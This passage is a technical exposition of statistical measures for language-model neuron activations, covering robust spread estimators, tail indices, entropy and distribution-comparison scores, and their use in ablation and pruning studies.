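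Ungated MLP neurons have asymmetric activation distributions, so the choice of centre affects the result. If a GELU neuron has a standard Gaussian pre-activation, its mean activation is 0.28, its median is 0 and its mode is −0.17. The mode is at GELU's minimum because the curve is flat there, so a wide range of pre-activations produces nearly the same output. For a ReLU neuron with the same pre-activation distribution, the mean is 0.40 and the median and mode are both 0.

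When a neuron's activations have two peaks, the mean can fall in the gap between them, and the median is not a safe substitute. If 51% of the values belong to the left peak, the median is at that peak's right edge, and a slightly different set of texts could move it to the other peak. The mode can jump in the same way when the peaks are similar in height, and its estimate also depends on the histogram's bin width.

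In the residual stream, the median separates coordinates that are large on nearly every token from those that are large on only a few. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) ranks all the absolute values in a layer over 50,000 text samples and treats the top 1% as extreme. It defines an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose median value is extreme, so a coordinate with massive activations on only a few samples would not qualify.

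### The factor 1.4826

Software and papers often multiply MAD by 1.4826 and treat the result as a standard deviation. The factor comes from the Gaussian distribution, where half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean (1/0.6745 ≈ 1.4826). Not all software applies the factor by default, so Rousseeuw advises checking before comparing results.

For a Laplace centred at zero, half of all values lie within b·ln 2 of the centre, and the standard deviation is b√2. The correct factor is therefore

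√2 / ln 2 = 2.04

For Laplace data, multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by the Gaussian factor 1.4826 underestimates the standard deviation by 27%. A cut-off at three estimated standard deviations is therefore at 2.18 true ones. A Laplace value lies more than k MADs from the median, in either direction, with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The cut-off is at 3 × 1.4826 = 4.45 MADs, so it flags 2^(−4.45), or 4.6%, of ordinary Laplace values, compared with 0.27% of Gaussian values.

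| Distribution | Correct factor | Values flagged by "median ± 3 × 1.4826 × MAD" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 1.48 | 0.27% |
| Logistic | 1.65 | 1.5% |
| Laplace | 2.04 | 4.6% |
| Student's t (ν = 3) | 2.26 | 4.2% |

In an MLP layer of Llama-3-8B, the rule would flag about 39 of the 14,336 neurons on a typical token if they were all Gaussian, and about 657 if they were all Laplace.

*Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) repeats the general rule of estimating the standard deviation by dividing MAD by the 75th percentile of the assumed distribution. This works if that distribution is symmetric about zero and has a variance of 1, but it corrects only the estimate of the standard deviation. For a Laplace distribution, 1.4% of values still lie more than three true standard deviations from the centre. To flag only 0.27% of them, as for a normal distribution,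 the cut-off must be 8.5 MADs instead of 4.45.

Wrongly assuming a Gaussian distribution does not always matter. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a method for finding language model layers corrupted by hardware faults, flags a layer if its score exceeds the median by more than five median absolute deviations (MADs). The paper equates this with about 3.4 standard deviations under Gaussian noise. A healthy layer would exceed the cut-off 0.04% of the time if the scores were Gaussian and 1.6% of the time if they were Laplace. But the faults in the paper's experiments exceeded the background by a factor of 10 to 100, so almost any cut-off would have found them.

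In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) also use 1.4826 in a test for whether a model saw a given problem during reinforcement learning. They measure how the model's hidden states respond to changes in the problem, compress the heavy-tailed results with a logarithm, and divide by 1.4826 times MAD. The same constant divides every score, so it has practically no effect on which problems rank as most suspicious. The constant causes errors when someone reads the result as a standard deviation or compares it with a Gaussian threshold.

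### When the extremes are the signal

Robust statistics grew out of the need to handle faulty data, such as a misplaced decimal point in a table of incomes. Rousseeuw describes the aim as finding a fit close to the one the data would give without the outliers. A neuron's largest values, however, are real outputs of the model and may be what the neuron contributes. In one experiment from *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), removing outlier channels raised perplexity from 7.83 to as much as 61.94.

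*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. It treats a largest value many standard deviations above a feature's mean as a sign of quality, because this suggests that the feature has learned to detect something specific. A measure designed to discount the largest values would discard that evidence.

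MAD cannot measure the spread of a ReLU neuron that is silent on more than half of tokens. The neuron's median activation is zero, and so are more than half of the distances from the median, so its MAD is zero however informative the neuron is on the remaining tokens. Qn and Sn are also zero, as is any other measure of spread with a 50% breakdown point. Suppose the neuron is zero on 51% of tokens and we multiply all its values by a huge number. Only 49% of the values change, so a measure with a 50% breakdown point must stay within a fixed limit, no matter how large the multiplier is. But any measure of spread must also grow in proportion to the multiplier, which is possible within a fixed limit only if the measure is zero.

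The interquartile range of a ReLU neuron's activations is zero if the neuron outputs zero on at least 75% of tokens, and the standard deviation with 5% trimmed at each end is zero if it outputs zero on at least 95%. The mean absolute value and the ordinary standard deviation are zero only if the neuron outputs zero on every token.

Neurons this inactive are common. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) cites measurements on BERT showing that more than 80% of inputs activated fewer than 10% of the feed-forward neurons. The average neuron was therefore inactive on at least 72% of inputs, so at least 44% of the neurons must have been inactive on more than half of the inputs. If "inactive" means exactly zero, all of those neurons have a MAD of zero.

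With a smooth activation function, MAD is small instead of zero, but the problem remains. Neuron B, the made-up feature detector, has the same variance as the Gaussian neuron A, but its MAD is 0.07, about a tenth of A's. If B responded twice as strongly to its feature, its variance would almost quadruple but its MAD would hardly change. MAD is an excellent measure of B's background noise, but it contains almost no information about the strength of B's response to the feature.

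### Several numbers instead of one

No single measure of spread can describe both the background and the response. Three kinds of number do so together: how often the neuron fires, how large its values typically are when it does, and one or two upper percentiles. For neurons A and B, counting a neuron as active when |x| exceeds 0.5, they are:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
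| MAD | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Firing rate | 62% | 0.96% |
| Median \|x\| when active | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 99.9th percentile of \|x\| | 3.3 | 16.4 |

For a neuron that is exactly zero when inactive, the firing rate and the size when active also explain the simpler summaries:

mean absolute value = firing rate × average size when active

average of x² = firing rate × average squared size when active

The firing rate requires a definition of "active". Pochinkov and Schoots count a neuron as active on tokens where its value is positive, which suits ReLU and GELU neurons. They do not use the firing rate for attention neurons, which have no activation function. In a gated neuron, the value can be strongly negative while the gate is wide open, so the sign of the gate input is a better criterion than the sign of the output. A threshold on |x| works for any neuron, but the firing rate then depends on the threshold,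 so both should be reported.

Estimating an upper percentile reliably requires enough tokens beyond it. For a Laplace neuron, 100,000 independent tokens leave about 100 values above the 99.9th percentile of |x|, which gives the estimate a relative standard error of about 1.4%. The maximum is less useful because it tends to rise as the sample grows, so maxima from studies with different numbers of tokens are not directly comparable.

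A researcher who must remove a thousand neurons needs a single score to rank them by, rather than several statistics for each neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots mostly rank neurons by the mean absolute value of their activations on one dataset relative to another.

### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator, from 1975, summarises how fast the whole tail shrinks, whereas an upper percentile describes only one point in it. The estimator assumes a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x falls like x to the power −α, where α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. For Student's t, α equals the degrees of freedom ν.

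To compute it for a neuron, sort the absolute values from largest to smallest, choose a number k, and average the logarithms of how far the top k values exceed the next one:

1/α = [ln(x₁/xₖ₊₁) + ln(x₂/xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(xₖ/xₖ₊₁)] / k

*Pareto models for risk management* (2019) notes that this is the maximum-likelihood estimate if the values above the cut-off follow an exact power law, called a Pareto distribution. Choosing k is difficult even then. According to *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017), a small k makes the estimate noisy and a large k is likely to bias it.

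Some papers instead report the exponent of the density, which is the tail index plus 1. *AlphaQ* (2026), which applies the estimator to the weights of language models, uses this convention, so its exponent of 3 corresponds to a tail index of 2, the boundary below which the variance is infinite.

An exponential tail has no tail index. It eventually falls faster than any power of x, so the correct α is infinite. Rácz, Ruppert and Filip (2020), in *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes*, express this by giving the exponential distribution an extreme-value index, 1/α, of zero. The Hill formula cannot return zero, because it averages positive logarithms. It gives a finite α for any data, and for an exponential tail that number depends mostly on the cut-off. With very large samples centred at zero, the estimates would be:

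| Share of values used | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t (ν = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Top 1% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 13 | 7.8 | 3.0 |

The estimate settles at 3 for Student's t and keeps rising for the other two. A researcher who looked only at the top 10% could easily mistake a Laplace distribution for a power law with an index of 3.

Kang, Yang and Rocha Neto (2026), in *IGLU*, applied the Hill estimator to neural network pre-activations. They were testing a new activation function whose parameter σ is meant to be small for heavy-tailed inputs. The tail index was 20.7 for GPT-2 Small, 23.2 for the small image transformer ViT-Tiny, and 10.4 for the convolutional image network ResNet-20. ResNet-20 did best with a small σ and the transformers with a larger one, which Kang and colleagues take as confirmation that the activation function should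 match the tails.

The tail indices for the transformers are better read as a sign that there is no power law. Student's t with 20.7 degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of only 3.4, and a Gaussian centred at zero would also give an index of 20.7 if the estimator used the top one in 50,000 values. Kang and colleagues do not report their cut-off, so we cannot tell from the indices which distribution the values follow. The indices are consistent with the nearly Gaussian pre-activations that Gurnee and colleagues found in most GPT-2 neurons. The evidence for a link to σ is weaker, because it comes from only three architectures, and ResNet-20 had its lowest test loss at σ = 0.1 but its highest accuracy at σ = 0.5.

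Before quoting a tail index, one should check that it is stable over a range of cut-offs and that a power law fits better than an exponential. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compares the two fits for weight matrices, and calls a matrix heavy-tailed only when the power law fits significantly better. For neurons, a simpler check is to take the values above a cut-off u and average the amount by which they exceed it. As u rises, this average stays at b for a Laplace distribution, shrinks for a Gaussian and grows in proportion to u for a power law. If it is roughly constant, the tail should be summarised by b rather than by a tail index.

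### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Measure | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the mean squared change in a linear readout | Variance | A few texts may supply most of it |
| Estimate the scale of a Laplace-like neuron centred at zero | Mean absolute value | One faulty value can ruin it |
| Measure background spread when a minority of values are extreme | Qn, or MAD without the factor 1.4826 | Zero if more than half of the values are equal |
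| Describe a neuron that is silent on most tokens | Firing rate and median size when active | Depends on the threshold for "active" |
| Flag unusual values | Percentiles of the neuron's own values | Needs enough independent tokens beyond the cut-off |
| Find a neuron's most typical value | Mode | Depends on bin width, and can jump between two peaks |
| Find coordinates that are large on nearly every token | Median | Misses values that are huge on only a few tokens |
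| Describe an exponential tail | Average excess over a high cut-off | Should stay constant as the cut-off rises |
| Describe a power-law tail | Hill estimator at several cut-offs | Returns a number even when there is no power law |

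## Mathematics: entropy and other information measures

Pochinkov and Schoots use standard deviation as one of their scores for deciding which neurons to remove, because a neuron whose value varies more can carry more information. They reason that a neuron with many different values has high entropy, while one that is always zero has none, and that standard deviation can capture this variation. They are right about entropy, but standard deviation tracks it reliably only among neurons whose distributions have the same shape.

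### Entropy and differential entropy

If a neuron takes a limited set of values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). A neuron that is always zero has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that alternates between 1 and −1 has 1 bit. The formula uses only the probabilities, so a neuron that alternates between 100 and −100 also has 1 bit, even though its variance is 10,000 times larger.

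For a continuous distribution with density f, the usual counterpart is differential entropy:

h = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

Differential entropy h depends on the units and can be negative. Multiplying every value by a positive s adds ln s to h, so doubling a neuron's scale adds 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. Among neurons whose activation distributions have the same shape, h is a constant plus ln σ, so entropy and variance rank them in the same order.

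### Which distribution has the most entropy

The effect of shape follows from another quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far a density p is from a density q:

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Let q be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², and let p be any other density with the same mean and variance. Splitting the logarithm gives

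D(p‖q) = −h(p) + average under p of [½ ln(2πσ²) + x²/2σ²]

The bracket depends on x only through x², whose average is σ² under both densities. Its average under p is therefore the same as under q, which is h(q). This leaves

D(p‖q) = h(q) − h(p)

Since the left side cannot be negative, no distribution with variance σ² has more entropy than the Gaussian, whose entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²). For a Laplace centred at zero, the bracket becomes ln(2b) + |x|/b. By the same proof, the Laplace has the most entropy, 1 + ln(2b), among distributions with a mean absolute value of b.

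| Entropy in nats | Variance of 1 | Mean absolute value of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 1.419 | 1.645 |
| Logistic | 1.405 | 1.673 |
| Laplace | 1.347 | 1.693 |
| Student's t (ν = 3) | 1.224 | 1.676 |

Treating a Laplace neuron as a Gaussian with the same variance overstates its entropy by 0.07 nats, or about 0.1 bits. Overestimating the standard deviation by 7.5% would have the same effect. Whether a neuron is Gaussian, logistic or Laplace therefore makes little difference to an estimate of its entropy.

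### Two neurons with the same variance

Shape matters far more when a neuron is usually silent. Neuron A is again a standard Gaussian. Neuron B is now exactly zero on 99% of tokens and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 100 on the other 1%. Both have a variance of 1.

Suppose we round both values to the nearest 0.1. Rounding a smooth distribution to steps of Δ gives an entropy of about h + log(1/Δ), so neuron A has about 2.05 + 3.32 = 5.4 bits of entropy.

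Neuron B's entropy has two parts. Whether the neuron is active contributes

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.081 bits

When the neuron is active, its value has an entropy of 8.7 bits, but it is active on only 1% of tokens, so this adds 0.087 bits. The total is 0.17 bits, about a thirtieth of neuron A's.

Variance therefore sets only an upper limit on entropy. At this resolution, a neuron with a variance of 1 can have at most about 5.4 bits of entropy, and it can have almost none if it is active rarely enough.

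### The spike at zero and the choice of bins

Differential entropy cannot describe neuron B, because no finite density can put 99% of the probability on a single point. ReLU neurons have the same problem. If we replace neuron B's spike with a narrow Gaussian, each tenfold reduction in the Gaussian's width lowers the differential entropy by about 2.3 nats, without limit.

Sorting the values into bins solves this, because every bin has an ordinary probability. But the result then depends on the bin width:

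| Bin width | Neuron A (bits) | Neuron B (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 8.7 | 0.20 |

An entropy figure for a neuron means little without the bin width. With bins wider than about 5, neuron B has more entropy than neuron A, because nearly all of A's values fall into the central bin. With narrow bins, each tenfold reduction in width adds 3.3 bits to A's entropy but only 0.03 to B's, because B has a non-negligible value on just 1% of tokens.

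Binned estimates are also slightly too low when the sample is small. The shortfall is roughly (m − 1)/(2n) nats for m occupied bins and n independent tokens. With 400 bins and 100,000 tokens, this is about 0.002 nats, although correlation between neighbouring tokens makes it larger.

### Information that later layers use

High entropy does not make a neuron useful to the rest of the model. The relevant quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

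I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy that X still has once Y is known. The input text determines a neuron's value, so the mutual information between the text and the neuron equals the neuron's entropy. Much of that information may be irrelevant to the next word.

Neuron B's original version has background noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of exact zeros. With activations rounded to the nearest 0.1, its entropy is about 2.2 bits, compared with 0.17 bits for the version with exact zeros. Almost all of the increase comes from the noise. In both versions, the activation can provide at most 0.081 bits of information about whether the neuron's feature is present, because that is the entropy of the feature's presence or absence. Neuron A has 5.4 bits of entropy, and possibly none of that is information about the feature.

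Rescaling a neuron can also raise its entropy without changing how the model uses it. If we multiply a gated neuron's up-projection weights by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, the model's predictions stay the same. The neuron's variance grows a hundredfold and its entropy at a fixed bin width rises by up to 3.3 bits, but its mutual information with the next word doesn't change.

Noise can replace the arbitrary choice of bin width. Suppose a later layer reads each neuron's value plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as a rough model of interference from other neurons. The reading provides ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01) = 3.3 bits about neuron A and 0.14 bits about the simplified neuron B. Real interference isn't independent and may not be Gaussian, so these numbers are only illustrative.

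Shabalin and Piotrowski find that the rare, large activations in a gated neuron's heavy tails capture much of the model's important behaviour, and they suggest that these activations represent important features. For a given variance, any heavy-tailed distribution has less entropy than a Gaussian. This is compatible with their finding because entropy is an average over all tokens, and a neuron that is inactive on 99% of them can still determine the output on the rest.

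### KL divergence as a neuron score

Pochinkov and Schoots wanted to remove one ability from a model, such as writing code, while keeping the others. Doing so requires a score that compares a neuron's activations on two datasets. They considered KL divergence but decided it was not a good general measure of importance.

Their main objection is that a large divergence does not show which dataset produces the wider distribution. Suppose a neuron's activations are Gaussian with mean 0 on both datasets. A divergence of 0.65 nats from the code distribution to the general-text one could mean that the standard deviation on code is either a third or 1.9 times that on general text. Removing the neuron makes sense only if it is more active on code. For Gaussians, computing the KL divergence in both directions would show which distribution is wider, because the divergence is larger when it starts from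 the wider one, but comparing the two standard deviations is much simpler.

They also point out that KL divergence takes a lot of computation and is hard to estimate for irregular distributions, such as the two-peaked one they found for an attention neuron in OPT-125M. With histograms, if a bin contains values from the code sample but none from the general-text sample, the formula divides by zero and the divergence becomes infinite, so the result depends on how the researcher fills empty bins. These objections are reasonable, but the paper's pruning comparison covers only scores based on firing rate, size and spread, so it does not measure how much worse KL divergence would perform.

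### Entropy over languages

The most widely used entropy score for neurons measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Language-Specific Neurons* as language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They fed models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and counted a neuron as active when its value after the activation function was above zero. In gated models they used the gate's value. They then divided each neuron's activation rate in each language by the sum of its rates over all the languages, and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution.

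A neuron might be active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of six other languages. Dividing these rates by their sum gives 0.67 for French and 0.056 for each of the others, with an entropy of 1.23 nats. A neuron equally active in all seven languages has the maximum entropy, ln 7 ≈ 1.95 nats. The division removes the overall level of activity, so a neuron with rates of 6% and 0.5% would also have an entropy of 1.23 nats. Tang and colleagues therefore required a minimum activation rate in at least one language (51.5% for LLaMA-2 70B), in addition to selecting the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

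They found about 23,000 language-specific neurons among that model's 2.29 million. Zeroing the Chinese ones lowered the quality of its Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale, as judged by GPT-4. Zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Related languages were less clearly separated. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as far as zeroing the Spanish neurons did (2.01). A variant that used the mean activation instead of the activation rate did more damage to languages other than the intended one.

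*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still uses LAPE, both for neurons and for sparse autoencoder features. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to English and 11 programming languages and found that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. They had trouble finding neurons specific to C# or Java, which the models represent much like several other programming languages.

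LAPE also uses only the sign of each activation. If a neuron's values lie between 1 and 2 on French text and between 3 and 4 on all other text, the neuron is always active, so it gets the maximum entropy even though its value identifies French perfectly.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from September, addresses this weakness by comparing complete histograms. For two languages with activation densities p and q, it computes the overlap coefficient:

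overlap = ∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx

The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share no values. For each neuron, the method divides the languages into the two groups that overlap least and treats the smaller group as the neuron's own languages. It then keeps the neurons with the lowest overlap between groups.

The researchers tested the method on seven languages, with 100,000 tokens of each and 400 histogram bins per neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B it selected 2,972 neurons as specific to one language, while LAPE selected 4,587. They then replaced each selected neuron's gate value on its own language with its mean on the other languages. On Wikipedia text, the damage per neuron to the intended language, averaged over the languages, was 4.9 times as large as with LAPE. On a second test set it was 5.4 times as large.

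English accounts for part of this advantage. Replacing LAPE's English neurons raised the model's loss on English text by 0.004 nats per token, compared with 1.47 for the overlap method's English neurons. About 70% of the overlap method's English neurons have a negative mean on English text, so it is hard to tell from their activation rates that they respond to English.

The size of the advantage depends on the replacement value. Setting the neurons to zero instead raised the loss on the intended language by an average of 0.37 nats for the overlap method and 0.41 for LAPE, although the overlap method still used fewer neurons. Zero is close to the normal value of many English neurons on English text, so setting them to zero changes little. Replacing values with the mean from other languages moves them much further, typically by one and a half to two standard deviations. Distance alone does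 not explain the damage, because moving randomly chosen neurons equally far raised the loss by 0.013 nats, compared with 1.2 for the selected ones.

Unlike entropy, the overlap coefficient is not sensitive to bin width. Any number of bins from 50 to 800 gave almost the same selection, because the overlap settles to a fixed value as the bins get narrower. It also stays the same when we multiply all of a neuron's values by a constant. The researchers tried several alternatives, including the Wasserstein distance between histograms, which grows with a neuron's scale:

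| Measure of difference | Neurons selected | Loss increase on the intended language (nats) | Ratio of damage on intended to other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap coefficient | 2,972 | 1.20 | 198 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 2,999 | 1.27 | 202 |
| Wasserstein distance | 5,603 | 0.96 | 81 |
| Wasserstein distance, same number of neurons | 2,972 | 0.62 | 117 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which prevents the infinite values that KL divergence can produce. It did about as well as the overlap coefficient. The Wasserstein distance depends on scale, and it did worse because it ranked the neurons with the largest variance first. A large shift in a high-variance neuron can still leave two languages hard to tell apart.

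The method can't measure how far apart two distributions are once they stop overlapping, because the coefficient is then always zero. It also assumes that a neuron belongs to the smaller group of languages, which leaves almost no neurons specific to Chinese. Most neurons that respond to Chinese also respond to Japanese, so the method assigns them to the pair. The experiments covered only seven languages and only models with SiLU gates.

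The paper also found that in gated neurons, the product of gate and up-projection was positive on almost exactly 50% of tokens in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. This rate is about the same for every language, so LAPE has almost nothing to measure. The gate itself was positive on only 25% of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. In the earlier gating calculation, a neuron had the Laplace kurtosis of 6 only if its gate was open on about 94% of tokens. Since the average is 25%, at most about a quarter of the neurons can have a rate that high. This suggests that the pooled histograms from the closely related Llama-3-8B have a sharper spike or longer tails than the fitted Laplace curves.

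### Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian

The Wasserstein distance becomes a measure of pure shape if each neuron is first rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, used it in this way to find neurons with unusual pre-activations. They computed

W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

where F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a share z of the neuron's rescaled pre-activations lie, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the same for a standard Gaussian. They also tried entropy, among other measures, but found the Wasserstein distance more effective at separating irregular neurons from the rest.

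A randomly chosen neuron in Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.050 from a Gaussian, much less than the 0.145 of a Laplace distribution. An irregular neuron in the same model had a distance of 0.524, about the same as a neuron that alternates between 1 and −1 (0.535).

Sawmya and colleagues then set many of the input weights to zero in 3% of the neurons in each MLP layer of Llama-3-8B. This degraded the model more when they chose the neurons with the largest Wasserstein distance than when they chose those with the largest variance. This shows that the shape of a neuron's distribution can help identify sensitive neurons that variance misses. But the experiment tests how well a neuron works without some of its weights, not how much the model depends on its output. An irregular distribution may be harder to reproduce with fewer weights.

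Kong and colleagues' 2025 experiments test the neurons' function more directly, because they leave the weights unchanged and set only negative pre-activations to zero. SiLU maps negative inputs to outputs between −0.28 and 0, so differences among these outputs can add at most about 0.02 to the variance of the gate's output. A variance-based analysis would give these differences little importance, and one based on activation rates would leave them out.

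But in Mistral 7B, clamping 1% of the neurons in each layer, chosen for their large Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian, raised perplexity as much as clamping about half of all neurons, chosen for being closest to Gaussian. Matching the effect of the 1% took about 35% of the near-Gaussian neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 20% in Qwen3 8B. Clamping the neurons far from Gaussian also did more damage to grammar, which Kong and colleagues measured by giving the models pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical and checking which sentence got the higher probability.

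In Llama, the extra errors were mainly on determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, rather than on nouns or main verbs. The early layers were the most sensitive. In Pythia models, the irregular neurons appeared within about the first 50 billion tokens of training, and their distance from a Gaussian increased along with the model's grammatical accuracy.

The controls in these experiments match either the number of clamped neurons or the rise in perplexity, but not how far clamping moves each neuron's value. Clamping may remove larger negative values from irregular neurons, which could explain part of the damage. A control like the one in the overlap study, which moved random neurons' values equally far, would test this.

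The simplified neuron B, with its spike at zero and rare extreme values, has a Wasserstein distance of 0.83 after rescaling. Ranking neurons by this distance would therefore mix rare-feature detectors with neurons that have two common values.

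## Experiments: ablating, pruning and thresholding neurons

Variance, entropy and similar scores describe the values a neuron takes, but not how much the model depends on them. To test that, researchers change the values and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Ablation replaces a neuron's value with a constant. Pruning permanently removes neurons or individual weights. Thresholding sets a neuron's value to zero only on the tokens where it is small.

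### Four scores for removing an ability

Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove one ability from a model while keeping the others. They compared four importance functions: firing frequency (the share of tokens on which the neuron's value is positive), mean absolute value, root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) and standard deviation.

They computed each function on a dataset the model should forget, such as code, and on one it should retain, such as general text. The neuron's score is the ratio of the two:

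score = importance on forget data / (importance on retain data + ε)

where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. They set the 2% of neurons with the highest scores to zero, recalculated the scores on the damaged model, and repeated this until no neurons were left. At each step they measured how much accuracy the model had lost on code and on general text. A good score produces a large gap between the two losses at some point along the way.

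The comparison covered OPT, Galactica and Pythia models with about 1.3 billion parameters and a RoBERTa model with 355 million. For MLP neurons, the choice of scoring function made little difference in OPT but a substantial one in Galactica. Mean absolute value performed well most consistently for both MLP and attention neurons, so Pochinkov and Schoots used it in most of their other experiments. With this score, the largest gap in OPT was 59.6 percentage points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia the largest gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 points for MLP neurons and 46.6 for attention neurons.

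The ranking of the scores changed when the task was reversed, so that the goal was to forget general text while retaining code. Mean absolute value was no longer the best score for MLP neurons, although it was still the most consistent overall. On attention neurons, some scores did worse than random pruning.

This is a weak test of whether Laplace neurons need a different score from Gaussian ones, because the score is a ratio. If a neuron's values are centred on zero and have the same shape on both datasets, mean absolute value, root mean square and standard deviation all give the same ratio, whatever the shape is.

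Suppose two neurons output zero when inactive. The first is active on 10% of code tokens and 1% of general-text tokens, always with the same value. The second is active on 1% of tokens in both, with a fixed value on general text and five times that value on code.

| Score | Active ten times as often on code | Active five times as strongly on code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firing frequency | 10 | 1 |
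| Mean absolute value | 10 | 5 |
| Root mean square | 3.2 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 5 |

Mean absolute value would remove the first neuron before the second, while root mean square and standard deviation would do the opposite. The better record of mean absolute value would make sense if firing more often on code is a better sign of a coding neuron than firing more strongly. The experiment can't confirm this, because each result combines thousands of neurons, including many on which the scores agree.

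A ratio also ignores the absolute size of a neuron's values, so a neuron with very large values can get a high score from a modest difference between the datasets. When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make Llama 2 7B less toxic, removing two batches of neurons, each with 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons, raised the model's perplexity above 100,000. Pruning attention neurons alone did not have this effect, and they suspect that the method had deleted a few MLP neurons with very large values that interact with layer normalisation.

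### When standard deviation is the right score

*STADE* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues, 2025) argues for standard deviation as a pruning metric. Its method removes individual weights rather than neurons, and is meant to preserve everything the model can do.

Suppose a layer adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, plus a constant B. Removing the weight W from an input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and changing the constant to B*, produces an average squared error of

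(B − B*)² + 2(B − B*)μW + (σ² + μ²)W²

If the constant can't change, the error is (σ² + μ²)W². Since σ² + μ² is the average of the squared input, the right score is |W| times the input's root mean square. If the constant can change, its best value is B* = B + μW, which supplies the missing input's average contribution. The error then falls to σ²W², so the right score is |W| times the input's standard deviation.

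So both papers can be right. Standard deviation suits a method that restores the mean of whatever it removes. Pochinkov and Schoots set neurons to zero without restoring the mean, so distance from zero matters more. A neuron that equals 5 on every token has a standard deviation of zero, but setting it to zero changes its value by 5. They also tried restoring the means of pruned attention neurons through the output constant, but found in early tests that it did not work well.

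The goals also differ. The derivation in STADE minimises squared error, which favours squared measures of activation size. This fits an observation the paper quotes from Wanda, an earlier pruning method based on the root mean square, that squared measures tended to work better than absolute ones. Pochinkov and Schoots want to do as much damage as possible on one dataset and as little as possible on another, and no similar derivation applies to their ratio.

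Although Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, their derivation uses only the mean and variance, so it also holds for a Laplace distribution or for a neuron that is almost always silent. But it assumes that the method removes one weight at a time. Removing several at once adds terms for the covariances between their inputs.

The choice between the two scores made little difference in practice. Removing half the weights of Llama-3-8B raised perplexity from 6.14 to 9.83 with Wanda and 9.87 with STADE. Ranking weights by size alone, without using activations, raised it to 205. With exactly two of every four neighbouring weights removed, STADE did better than Wanda on Llama-3-8B (23.08 against 24.31) but worse on the original Llama-7B (12.30 against 11.52).

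The clearest support for the theory comes from pruning one type of matrix at a time in Llama-7B. Removing 70% of the weights in the matrices that take the gated MLP neurons' activations as input raised perplexity from 5.68 to 7.20 when the pruning score used the root mean square, and to 7.03 when it used the standard deviation.

In the same test, removing 80% of the weights that compute attention values gave a perplexity of 8.40 when the weights were scored with the root mean square and 690 with the standard deviation. STADE treats the inputs that follow a normalisation layer as centred on zero, which would make the two scores identical. Since the resulting models were so different, some of these inputs must have non-zero means. This is possible because normalisation acts on all the coordinates of one token, whereas μ is the average of one coordinate over many tokens, and Llama's version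 of normalisation does not subtract a mean at all. The standard deviation score had the smaller predicted error but gave the far worse model, so in this layer, at least, squared error in the output is a poor guide to the model's loss.

### Setting neurons to their most common value

If damage depended only on the squared change in a neuron's value, the mean would always be the best constant replacement. Pochinkov and colleagues compared the mean with "peak ablation", which divides a neuron's values into bins and replaces every value with the midpoint of the bin containing the most values. They expected peak ablation to do less damage because the rest of the model often receives that value.

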